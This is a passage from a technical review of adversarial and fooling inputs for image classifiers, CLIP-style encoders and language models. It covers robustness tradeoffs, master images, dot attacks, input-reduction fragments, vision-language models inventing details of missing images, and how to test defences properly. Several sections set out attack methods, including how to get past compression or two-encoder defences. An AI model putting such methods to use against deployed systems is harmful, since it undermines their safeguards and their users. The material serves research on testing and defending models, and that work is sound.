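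Nobody can build this classifier for photographs, because it needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, including those nobody has taken. If it used only the training images, a new picture of a cat might be closer to a dog than to any of the cats. The separation in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two different photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel. Apart from near-duplicates, images with randomly assigned labels would probably pass the same test, but that would not make the labels learnable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular datasets and not the full distributions, but argue that close images of different classes are rare enough not to appear in the test sets.

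They also replied directly to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in the constructed task aren't separated, because the Gaussian features overlap and x₁ is sometimes wrong. The limit of 19δ also holds only if the perturbation is at least as large as the distance between the two means of each weak feature, and the usual perturbations are much smaller than the distances between real classes. This is a fair reply to the claim that the conflict is inherent in image classification, but Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of it. They pointed out that even if a perfect classifier exists, networks may get their present accuracy from fragile features, which robust training would remove.

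### What current training lacks

Yang and colleagues blamed the gap between their theorem and practice on networks that either change their output too sharply near real images or are smooth but generalise poorly from training images to new ones. They measured sharpness as the largest change in output per unit of perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a sharpness of 426 and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training cut the sharpness to 26 and raised robust accuracy to 43.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%. The adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on its training images, scoring 99.8% without an attack and about 93% under attack, but its robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on new images.

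Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed these gaps. Added to TRADES with a weight of 6, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy. On SVHN, both accuracies rose, to 93.5% clean and 63.2% robust, although ordinary training with dropout still scored 96.7% on clean images. Dropout helped plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 less, raising clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowering robust accuracy. These results support the view that poor generalisation is part of the problem, but robust accuracy was measured with a ten-step attack, and most of the gap remains.

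### Scaling up on CIFAR-10

If generalisation is the problem, more data should help. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested how much. The best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then close to 100%, while the best robust accuracy at 8/255 was 71% on RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper's best network reached 74% after training on 300 million synthetic images, about 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

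To predict what further scaling would bring, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other constants come from the fit, and B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. Making the network larger shrinks the first term, and adding images shrinks the next. Neither affects E, which sets a floor under the loss.

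In a related fit, the best use of extra computation depends on image quality. With 100 times as much computation and poor synthetic images, it is best to make the network about 29 times larger and the dataset only 3.5 times larger. With good images, it is best to make the network about 13 times larger and the dataset about 7 times larger, because the network learns more from each new image.

The fitted laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the 74% network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change the curve.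 It is still a strong reason to think that scale alone won't close the gap soon. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still described networks as far less robust than human vision.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Some of the missing accuracy may be impossible to recover. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and found that some no longer looked like their original class. In one example, people disagreed with the label "horse" after the attack. The researchers estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of all attacked images, which puts human accuracy near 90% as well.

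A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore require a network to give answers that people would consider wrong. If the best network missed all the invalid images, they account for well over a third of its 26% error rate, and the real gap to human performance is 16 points instead of 26. The human study was small, so these figures are rough.

The invalid images also weaken the argument from separated classes. Photographs of different classes in CIFAR-10 are at least 0.212 apart, yet a change of 0.031 (8/255) sometimes made people reject the original label. The photographs in a dataset can therefore be well separated even when the full sets of images that people would assign to each class are not. Some loss of robust accuracy at 8/255 is then unavoidable on CIFAR-10, though much less than the loss seen in current networks. This has little bearing on fooling images, since an image of static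 is nowhere near the border between two recognisable classes.

### ImageNet, and how training affects outlier detection

On ImageNet, the loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. Yang and colleagues found that, for perturbations of only 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 7.9% to 82.3% and lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports clean accuracy for ResNet-50 networks trained on the full ImageNet with increasing perturbations, whose limits are presumably in 255ths of the pixel range.

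| Perturbation limit in training | Clean accuracy | Average AUROC on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.90% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 73.75% | 87% |
| 1 | 72.13% | 86% |
| 2 | 69.13% | 83% |
| 4 | 63.94% | 80% |
| 8 | 54.55% | 71% |

At a limit of 8, the network loses more than 21 points. Newer robust classifiers are more accurate, and the four that Reznik and colleagues tested had clean accuracies of up to 79.7%, which is higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's. This doesn't show that robustness no longer reduces accuracy, because the fair comparison is with an ordinary network of the same design and training data.

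The last column shows that these networks also became worse at detecting ordinary outliers. Krumpl and colleagues tested them in a larger study of 56 ResNet-50 networks, using 21 detection scores and eight sets of outliers. The 56 networks differed only in their training, none of which aimed at outlier detection. Among networks with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.19%, the more accurate ones tended to detect outliers better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the networks in this range were adversarially trained, so the trend largely reflects the pattern in the table.

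This is partly because a network is less confident on photographs it misclassifies, which makes them harder to tell from outliers. Across the 56 networks, confidence alone separated outliers from correctly classified photographs with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. A score called GRAM, which uses statistics of the features in many layers, reached 89.7% in both cases. Adversarial training also shrinks the gaps between logits, and many detection scores rely on these gaps.

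Above 76.19%, extra accuracy appears to have stopped helping. The correlation turned slightly negative, at −0.082, which Krumpl and colleagues describe as a decline, but accuracy explains less than 1% of the variation in rank here. Some modern training methods may do harm, such as MixUp and CutMix, which train on combinations of two photographs. They narrow the range of the largest logits, so the values for photographs and outliers overlap more.

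The combination of training method and detection score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Scores such as SCALE and ReAct worked very well on the standard network but much less reliably on others, probably because their developers had tuned them to standard training. A designer who retrains a network to make it more accurate or robust should therefore retest the detector.

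All of these outliers came from fixed sets, so the lower scores of adversarially trained networks don't mean the networks are easier to fool. In the RATIO comparison, adversarial training made detection worse on unaltered outliers but much better on outliers that an attacker had altered.

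## Fooling inputs for image-text models and language models

Researchers tested most of the defences above on classifiers with a fixed list of classes, many of them trained on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Newer models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Despite this broad training, models that score images against text still fail badly when someone searches for fooling images. There is less evidence about chat models, because most tests of them didn't use optimised inputs.

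### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. If g(x) is the embedding of image x and f(c) is that of caption c, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / ( ‖g(x)‖ · ‖f(c)‖ )

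Training teaches an image-text model to score each image higher with its own caption than with other captions. To classify a photograph, the model scores it against texts such as "a photo of a robin" and picks the text with the highest score. To search a collection, it scores every image against a single text and ranks the images.

The highest possible score is 1, but a photograph and a fitting caption typically reach only about 0.3, an angle of 73 degrees. Image and text embeddings lie in different regions, separated by a distance called the modality gap. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) suspected that this gap leaves room for an attack, because an image unlike any photograph might get closer to captions than real photographs can.

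### One image for many captions

Freiberger and colleagues looked for a single image that matches many captions at once, by maximising its score with whichever caption currently fits worst:

min over captions c₁, …, c_n of s(x, c_k)

They called the results CLIPMasterPrints and found them in three ways:

- Gradient ascent started from a random image and took 1,000 steps. The result looks much like noise.
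- An evolutionary search needed only CLIP's scores. It varied the 7,056 numbers from which an image generator's decoder builds a picture, and tried about 560,000 pictures.
- PGD started from an existing picture and changed each pixel value by at most 15/255. The result still resembles the original picture, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to a fooling image.

The first test used the titles of ten famous paintings. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. The gradient image scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles, the PGD image 0.45 to 0.49, and the evolved image 0.32 to 0.38. Unoptimised noise never scored above 0.18.

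The second test targeted 25 ImageNet classes with 1,250 validation photographs in total. The gradient image outscored all but one of these photographs on their own class names, the PGD image all but three, and the evolved image all but 26. The images also worked for related words not used in the search. On the other 975 classes, the gradient image still outscored 87.3% of the photographs. PGD also fooled BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that Freiberger and colleagues describe as improvements on CLIP.

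Master images threaten image search much more than classification. An image that matches 25 captions equally well ranks first in a search for each one, but a softmax over the same captions would give each a probability of only 4%. A master image is therefore a fooling image in the strict sense only if it also favours one class.

### Three mitigations

Freiberger and colleagues tried three defences. The most successful narrowed the modality gap by moving image and text embeddings towards each other, each by a quarter of the distance between their averages. They chose this amount to keep accuracy as close as possible to the original. They say it preserves CLIP's performance but give no accuracy figure.

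The table shows the share of photographs that each image outscored in the 25 target classes.

| Search | Original model | Old image, narrowed gap | New image, narrowed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolution | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| PGD | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The old fooling images became almost useless, but searching for new ones recovered much of the loss. At 63.2%, the new image would seldom rank first in search results, because it would have to outscore every photograph of the class. However, it had to match 25 captions at once. An attacker who needs to match only one caption has an easier task, which the experiment did not test.

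Another defence retrained the model on fooling images. Every training batch included a noise image and a fooling image, both labelled with a special "off-manifold" token. The evolutionary search updated the fooling image after each training step. Scores for noise and for the original fooling image fell well below those of photographs, but a fresh search against the retrained model found an image that scored about as well as the average photograph. This is the same failure as in the MNIST retraining, even though the fooling image here changed throughout training.

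The last defence left CLIP unchanged and added a separate network trained to detect PGD images. The network correctly classified 99.01% of a test set, half of which was unaltered photographs. Such a filter reduces accuracy only when it rejects a real photograph. But all the fooling images came from one method aimed at one small CLIP model, and Freiberger and colleagues did not attack CLIP and the filter together.

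### A few coloured dots on a white canvas

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) adapted the SPOOF attack to image encoders in *SPOOK*. They ran the same search from a white canvas, but kept a change if it raised the image's score with a chosen target. After 50,000 attempts per target, the image was still white apart from a few hundred dots.

They attacked OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3, an image encoder trained on images without captions. For DINOv3, each target was the average embedding of the photographs in one ImageNet class. The last column shows how often the intended target ranked first out of 1,000.

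| Encoder and targets | Median score, photographs | Median score, dots | Target ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ImageNet class names | 0.272 | 0.335 | 94.1% |
| OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | 0.341 | 0.355 | 87.6% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet class averages | 0.610 | 0.637 | 85.8% |

These images, unlike the master images, favour one target over 999 others, as a fooling image should. The same number of random dots put the target first only 0.1% of the time, which is chance. The attack takes under 12 seconds per target on one GPU.

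The DINOv3 result means the modality gap can't be the whole explanation, because that encoder compares images only with images. The gap may still make CLIP easier to fool. When Gupta and colleagues attacked OpenCLIP using image embeddings as targets instead of text, the success rate of fooling on ImageNet fell from 94.1% to 27.8%.

Larger models resisted the attack somewhat better. It succeeded on 96.5% of targets for the smallest DINOv3 model, 85.8% for the middle one and 72.5% for the largest. However, the number of attempts was fixed, so larger models may only take longer to fool, as AlexNet did with static.

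The attack failed almost completely when it started from static instead of a blank canvas, probably more because of the search than the encoder. Changing one value in a noisy image has little effect, and the search found only about 50 changes worth keeping. Freiberger's gradient search also started from a random image, yet it produced the highest scores in that study.

Small changes to the image remove most of the dots' effect. On a sample of 64 class names, JPEG compression reduced OpenCLIP's failures from 93.8% to 14.1%, and cropping the image to 90% reduced them to 4.7%. Images made for one encoder also rarely fooled another, succeeding only about 1% of the time even between two versions of CLIP. A designer could therefore compress every image or compare the outputs of two encoders. But the search for these images did not account for either defence, and an attacker could do so by scoring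 each candidate after compression or on both encoders. The study also did not measure how much compression or cropping would harm the ranking of real photographs.

### Deleting words until nothing is left

Text has its own version of the problem. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, took questions that a model could answer and removed words until only a meaningless fragment remained, much as Carter and colleagues later did with pixels. They defined the importance of a word as the drop in the model's confidence in its answer y when that word is missing:

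importance of word i = p(y | full text) − p(y | text without word i)

Feng and colleagues' method, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats for as long as the model's answer stays the same. A gradient quickly approximates the importance of every word at once. To find shorter fragments, they explored up to five alternative deletions at each step instead of always deleting the least important word.

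They applied this to three tasks. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a photograph. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

One SQuAD paragraph says that Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

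In another example, a paragraph names the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. The method removed the word "Broncos" first. The question then no longer identified the team, but the model still chose the Broncos' ground with about 90% confidence. This weakens the objection that the paragraph suggests the answer without any question.

Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task (for SNLI, the table averages three labels), all of which the model had answered correctly. The model gives the same answers to the fragments by construction, so it is right on all of them. People were not:

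| Task | People, full text | People, fragments | People, fragments after retraining | Words left, before and after | Model accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6% | 31.7% | 51.6% | 2.3, 5.0 | 77.4%, 78.0% |
| SNLI | 69.3% | 47.0% | 48.9% | 1.5, 2.2 | 85.7%, 85.7% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% | 2.3, 2.9 | 61.6%, 61.5% |

The retraining resembles outlier exposure, with the fragments as outliers. It maximises

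sum over normal examples of log p(y | x) + λ · sum over fragments of H( p(· | x′) )

H is the entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction again on the retrained models, so the figures describe new fragments, not those used in training. The shortened question "Did" became "spend Astor money on ?", with 52% confidence. Accuracy on normal examples barely changed. Retraining on randomly shortened questions did not help, just as training on random noise did little for images.

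This is better evidence than a test on old fragments, but the improvement is uneven. SNLI sentences still shrank to about two words, and people understood them hardly any better than before. The attack only deletes words from real questions, so it doesn't test how the retrained models respond to arbitrary strings.

Unlike the dots, many fragments work on other models. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 SNLI fragments to a second model with a different design, it gave the same answer 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. The models had probably learned the same patterns from the dataset. The word "dancing" may be a real clue to the label in SNLI, even though a person can infer very little from it.

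### Recent models that answer in words

Unlike a softmax classifier, a chat model doesn't have to choose from a fixed set of classes. It can respond that an image shows nothing or that a question makes no sense, but how often it does so depends heavily on the prompt.

The most direct test with noise used two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-OWL2. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) describes showing them Gaussian noise and asking questions whose correct answer was "no". On one set of questions, they answered correctly 69% and 72% of the time.

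In a related test of newer models, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without any image. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models of late 2025 described details of the non-existent image over 60% of the time. In the remaining cases, they mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. One model reported the Texas plate "BYR 3342". Asked about a celestial object, three models named Saturn, Mars and the Moon.

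Telling the models to rely on the visual evidence raised the error rate, and most then described missing images 90–100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues also found that newer versions of a model could have higher rates than older ones, which suggests that progress alone may not fix the problem. The models described missing images less often in their public chat interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question brought the rate back up.

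The 60% figure may be somewhat too high as a measure of invented descriptions, because another model, GPT-5, judged the answers and the count includes every answer that did not express doubt. The figure also comes from tests with missing images rather than meaningless ones, and a model that invents a licence plate when it receives no image might still identify static correctly.

Image-text models also seem to give baseless answers when they are forced to choose. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports several models' answers to a multiple-choice question about a missing image, with no option to decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall, GPT-5 chose a person's arm and Mistral Medium chose a building. Models do sometimes object when a question leaves room for it. In *VisionTrap* (2025), which collects unanswerable questions about images, one response pointed out that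 goldfish don't have dreams that anyone can decode.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes two causes for answers that don't depend on the image. A model may guess from the wording of the question, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Removing telltale wording from the training data might fix the first problem but not the second. The researchers could predict from a model's internal activations which answers didn't depend on the image, but they present the division into two causes as a hypothesis.

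The evidence on meaningless text is mostly anecdotal. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) includes a case in which Qwen3.5-9B drafted a sensible reply to a string of symbols, calling it unclear and asking for clarification. The model then kept redrafting this reply instead of finishing. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes how to generate system prompts that are 65–90% gibberish and might steer a model's answers. However, a real exam question follows each prompt, so the input as a whole is not meaningless.

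None of these tests searched for static or a blank canvas that a chat model would confidently describe. *GHOST* (2025) optimised images to make LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL report an object that people could not find in them, but its images look natural. Chat models usually pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, so images that fool the encoder would be a good starting point for this search. The language model might repeat the encoder's error, or it might detect that the rest of the canvas is blank.

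## Testing whether a defence removes the weakness or moves it

A defence may stop one kind of search for fooling images but leave the network open to another. For example, AlexNet mostly resisted new CPPN patterns after retraining, but Nguyen and colleagues did not report testing it against static. A tester needs several searches, different enough that one can succeed where another fails, to find out whether a defence has removed the weakness or only moved it.

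### A test procedure

Each step below guards against a different way for a defence to look better than it is.

1. Attack the whole defence, including its rejection score. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties people believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. An attacker who knows which property a detector checks can try to make images without it, as LOTS did to OpenMax by copying its class means. Spigler acknowledged that attacking only the classifier's output favours systems that compute their confidence in a more complicated way.

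2. Change the image generator. The way an attacker builds images limits what the search can find. Mutating pixels gives static, CPPNs give regular patterns, and the decoder of a generative model gives object-like shapes. A network may have learned to reject one of these styles, so at least one generator should be new to it.

3. Change the starting point. Many searches end close to where they began. The coloured dots that fooled OpenCLIP worked on a white canvas but almost never on static. A tester should try static, smooth noise, blank canvases and photographs of unknown objects.

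4. Raise the search budget until the success rate stops rising. The number of steps is a poor measure of the budget by itself, because the size of the steps matters too. When Spigler made the generator learn 100 times faster, fooling an ordinary network took 2.66 updates on average instead of 63.5. The timing of the successes is also informative. At the 99% threshold, successful attacks on COOL took about 313 of the 10,000 updates allowed, so extra updates would probably have added little. The direct attack on Spigler's autoencoder took about 5,500 when it succeeded, so the limit may have cut off other attempts.

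5. Try images made against other networks, including an undefended network and a simplified copy of the defended one. If these images succeed more often than the direct attack, the direct attack was too weak. Old images are not enough, however, as the fifteen rounds of retraining on MNIST showed.

6. Measure accuracy at the threshold that defines a successful attack. Multiplying every confidence by 0.89 would stop every attack at a 90% threshold and leave clean accuracy unchanged, but thresholded accuracy would fall to zero.

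7. Ask people what the successful images show. A search that ends in a recognisable digit has not found a fooling image. Without this check, the 100% success rate against Spigler's heavily regularised autoencoder would look like a complete failure, although the images closely resembled real digits.

The figure to report is the highest success rate from any of the searches, since an attacker would choose that search.

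### What no success in 200 trials proves

Spigler's main test made 200 attempts to fool the autoencoder, and all of them failed. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The probability that all 200 fail is (1 − p)^200. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.49%

If 200 trials in a row fail, the true success rate is below about 1.5% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce 200 straight failures less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials without a success.

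A success rate of 1.49% is still useful to an attacker, who would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

The bound for each digit is much looser because each had only 20 trials, and 20 failures bound the attack's success rate for that digit below 13.9%. Spigler's direct attack succeeded in 2 of 200 trials (1%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.1%.

These bounds apply only to the generator used, with its starting images, step size and budget. Zero successes with a single-layer generator doesn't show how often a CPPN would succeed. The bounds also apply to only one trained network, and another training run might turn out differently. If a designer trained ten networks separately and all ten resisted, up to 26% of training runs could still produce a vulnerable network. A certificate avoids this statistical uncertainty, but only for the images it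 covers.

### A defence that hid its gradients

A defence can look strong or weak depending on the attack, and attacks can contain mistakes. Both happened with a defence against adversarial examples that Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built without adversarial training in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their network receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It makes a separate prediction from each of several layers. They had found that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction for a photograph of a dog to "car", the earlier layers' predictions often remain "dog".

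They combined the predictions with a new rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers. Each class's score is the median or k-th highest of the resulting values. Suppose two layers give "dog" a logit of 2 and "car" 0, while a fooled layer gives "dog" 0 and "car" 10. Averaging gives "car" the higher score, 3.3 against 1.3 for "dog". CrossMax with the median gives "dog" 0 and "car" −2, so the prediction is "dog".

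Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, which beat the best earlier results by 5 and 9 points. They also found that optimising an image from scratch for a chosen class gave pictures people could interpret, and took this as support for the hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it usually produce interpretable images.

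An independent evaluation in November 2024 reported that an adaptive attack reduced robust accuracy almost to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its own limit of 8/255 on changes to the image. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of the change from the original photograph. The total change reached about 30.5/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20. The evaluators acknowledged the mistake.

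They then corrected the attack and added results from a second group. In the new version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images per dataset. The rows from PGD to the last set of changes show the remaining accuracy as they improved their attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
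|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of both groups' attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On both datasets, the PGD attack improved most when CrossMax was replaced with a plain average and the resulting images were transferred to the real defence. CrossMax had made the gradients misleading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had wanted the deciding layer to keep changing as an attacker raised its score, and this probably also made the attacker's search harder. Attacking the whole defence therefore means trying to change its final decision, even if the best way to do so is to craft images against a simpler copy. With only 100 images,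 the final figures are uncertain by about six points either way, far less than the drop from AutoAttack.

Two standard checks would have exposed the weak attack earlier. The first is to plot the network's loss around an image. The plot was full of spikes, and became much smoother when Zhang and colleagues fixed or averaged the randomness. For the second check, they retrained the last layer so that every test image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of these examples. A tester could adapt the second check to fooling images by training a copy of a network to accept a known kind of static and checking whether the search for fooling images finds it.

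Fort replied that the defence still had non-trivial robustness. He measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 under properly limited attacks, using a stronger model that drew on all 54 layers of a ResNet152. This is consistent with the 14%, which came from a weaker model trained with public code. Zhang and colleagues could not test the stronger models because their developers had not released them. But a figure just above 20% would be less than half of the 48% originally reported.

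Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience attacked images of a house and the sea and asked them to choose from a limited set of labels. Most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the network had. This is a fair objection to the benchmark, and other researchers have estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels. But two images and a restricted choice of labels are too little evidence that this explains most of the defence's failures. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations were interpretable and others did not seem to be.

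The interpretable pictures are the result most relevant to fooling images. This network produced them despite having low robust accuracy, although many people would take a search that ends in a recognisable cat as evidence of robustness. An earlier defence, ME-Net, had shown the same combination. Neither evaluation used the improved attack to search for unrecognisable images, so it is still unclear how well the defence resists them.

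Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program. For fooling images, that program should confirm that every pixel value is valid and that the network's confidence stays high after rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Rozsa and colleagues took a similar precaution in their attack on OpenMax, testing only images with whole-number pixel values.

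### Detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them

Theory can also help judge whether a reported result is plausible. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector that handles perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier that handles perturbations of size ε/2. A detector handles perturbations of a given size if it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered by up to that amount.

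If the detector accepts an input, the classifier uses its label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts and uses that image's label. The search always has at least one image to find, because the detector accepts the original photograph, which is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original photograph, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. The search could take impossibly long, but it needs no extra training data.

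Tramèr used this theorem to check 14 published detectors. One had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for Euclidean changes of up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that size, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. That doesn't prove the results wrong, but most of these papers had not used adaptive attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. Certified results fit the theorem much better. A certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, close to the 39% that a certified classifier had at 4/255.

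The limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their constructed task also applies to detectors, at twice the perturbation size. (Tramèr's paper gives half the size, but the theorem implies twice.) In the earlier example, a detector with 99% clean accuracy could have at most 19% robust accuracy against changes of 0.12 per feature.

This theorem covers only attacks that start from a correctly labelled image and stay within ε of it. Static is usually much further from any photograph, so the theorem does not limit how well a detector can reject fooling images. A detector could accept all static and still meet the theorem's conditions. Rejecting static may therefore be much easier than classifying altered photographs, which is consistent with ACET's low confidence on adversarial noise and small loss of accuracy. The theorem does apply to detectors such as TriScore when their developers claim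 that they catch altered photographs.

### When a network can learn to reject outliers

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied a problem closer to fooling images. A learner trains only on images from known classes, then must classify new images from those classes and reject outliers. They call the problem learnable if, for any known images and outliers within some permitted range, the learner's average error approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows.

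If known images and outliers can overlap, the problem is not learnable for any useful set of networks, because the same image might be known in one case and an outlier in another. The problem can remain unlearnable even when they never overlap. Suppose the training set contains no pictures of black cats. A black cat might be a known image that hasn't appeared yet, or it might be an outlier. The training data are the same in both cases, so no learner can be sure which it is.

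Fang and colleagues proved that, when outliers never overlap with known images, fully connected networks can learn to detect them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even in the simplest version, with one known class, the network must be able to represent almost every way of dividing all possible images into accepted and rejected ones. No real network is large enough for that. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere, although they prove more favourable results when outliers differ clearly from the known images in both content and style.

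Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture from Fang's earlier work by showing that a lack of overlap does not always make detection learnable, even if the learner may use as many training images as it needs. But detection is learnable if every outlier is more than a fixed distance τ from every possible known image. The learner can then accept inputs within τ of a training image and reject all others. This rule never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer known images as the training set grows. If the known images also fit within a bounded region, as valid images do, the number of training images needed has a fixed upper limit.

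This result applies to fooling images because static is normally far from every photograph. The rule also protects against an attacker, because if no outlier lies within τ of a training image, no search can find one there. Most of the other results concern average error on outliers from a fixed distribution, but an attacker can study the detector and then choose a rare image.

τ is hard to choose. In pixel space, a τ small enough to exclude every unrecognisable image would probably also exclude most new photographs, as with RBF units. An almost blank canvas with a few coloured dots may be closer to a photograph of a clear sky than two photographs of dogs are to each other. Measuring distance between a network's features has the same weakness as DUQ and SNGP, since an attacker can search for static with the right features. The theorem shows that a gap is enough for learning, but not that any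 distance we can compute puts a gap between photographs and fooling images.

### Networks that ignore too much

Training a network to ignore changes can also go too far. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes overly sensitive networks, which change their answer when the image still shows the same thing, from overly invariant ones, which keep their answer when a small change has altered what people see. Defences against excessive sensitivity made excessive invariance worse. Tramèr and colleagues found small changes that provably could not alter certified networks' answers, although people said the class had changed. They traced excessive invariance to features in standard datasets that predict the class too robustly.

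Their result concerns small changes to recognisable images, so it doesn't prove that resisting fooling images must reduce accuracy. But certificates of low confidence can create a similar problem. If a ball around an outlier is large enough to contain a recognisable digit, a network that provably has low confidence throughout the ball must also reject that digit. Fooling images also involve a kind of excessive invariance, since a network may give static the same answer as a photograph. Making its labels more stable near photographs doesn't by itself make the network distinguish the two.

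### What counts as unrecognisable

The last step of the test procedure requires a definition of "unrecognisable", and people's answers depend on the question they are asked. In eight experiments on five sets of images, Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a network had chosen or to pick the best label themselves. Zhou and Firestone usually reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of images on which people agreed with the network. The table compares the two measures for the images made by Nguyen and colleagues.

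| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

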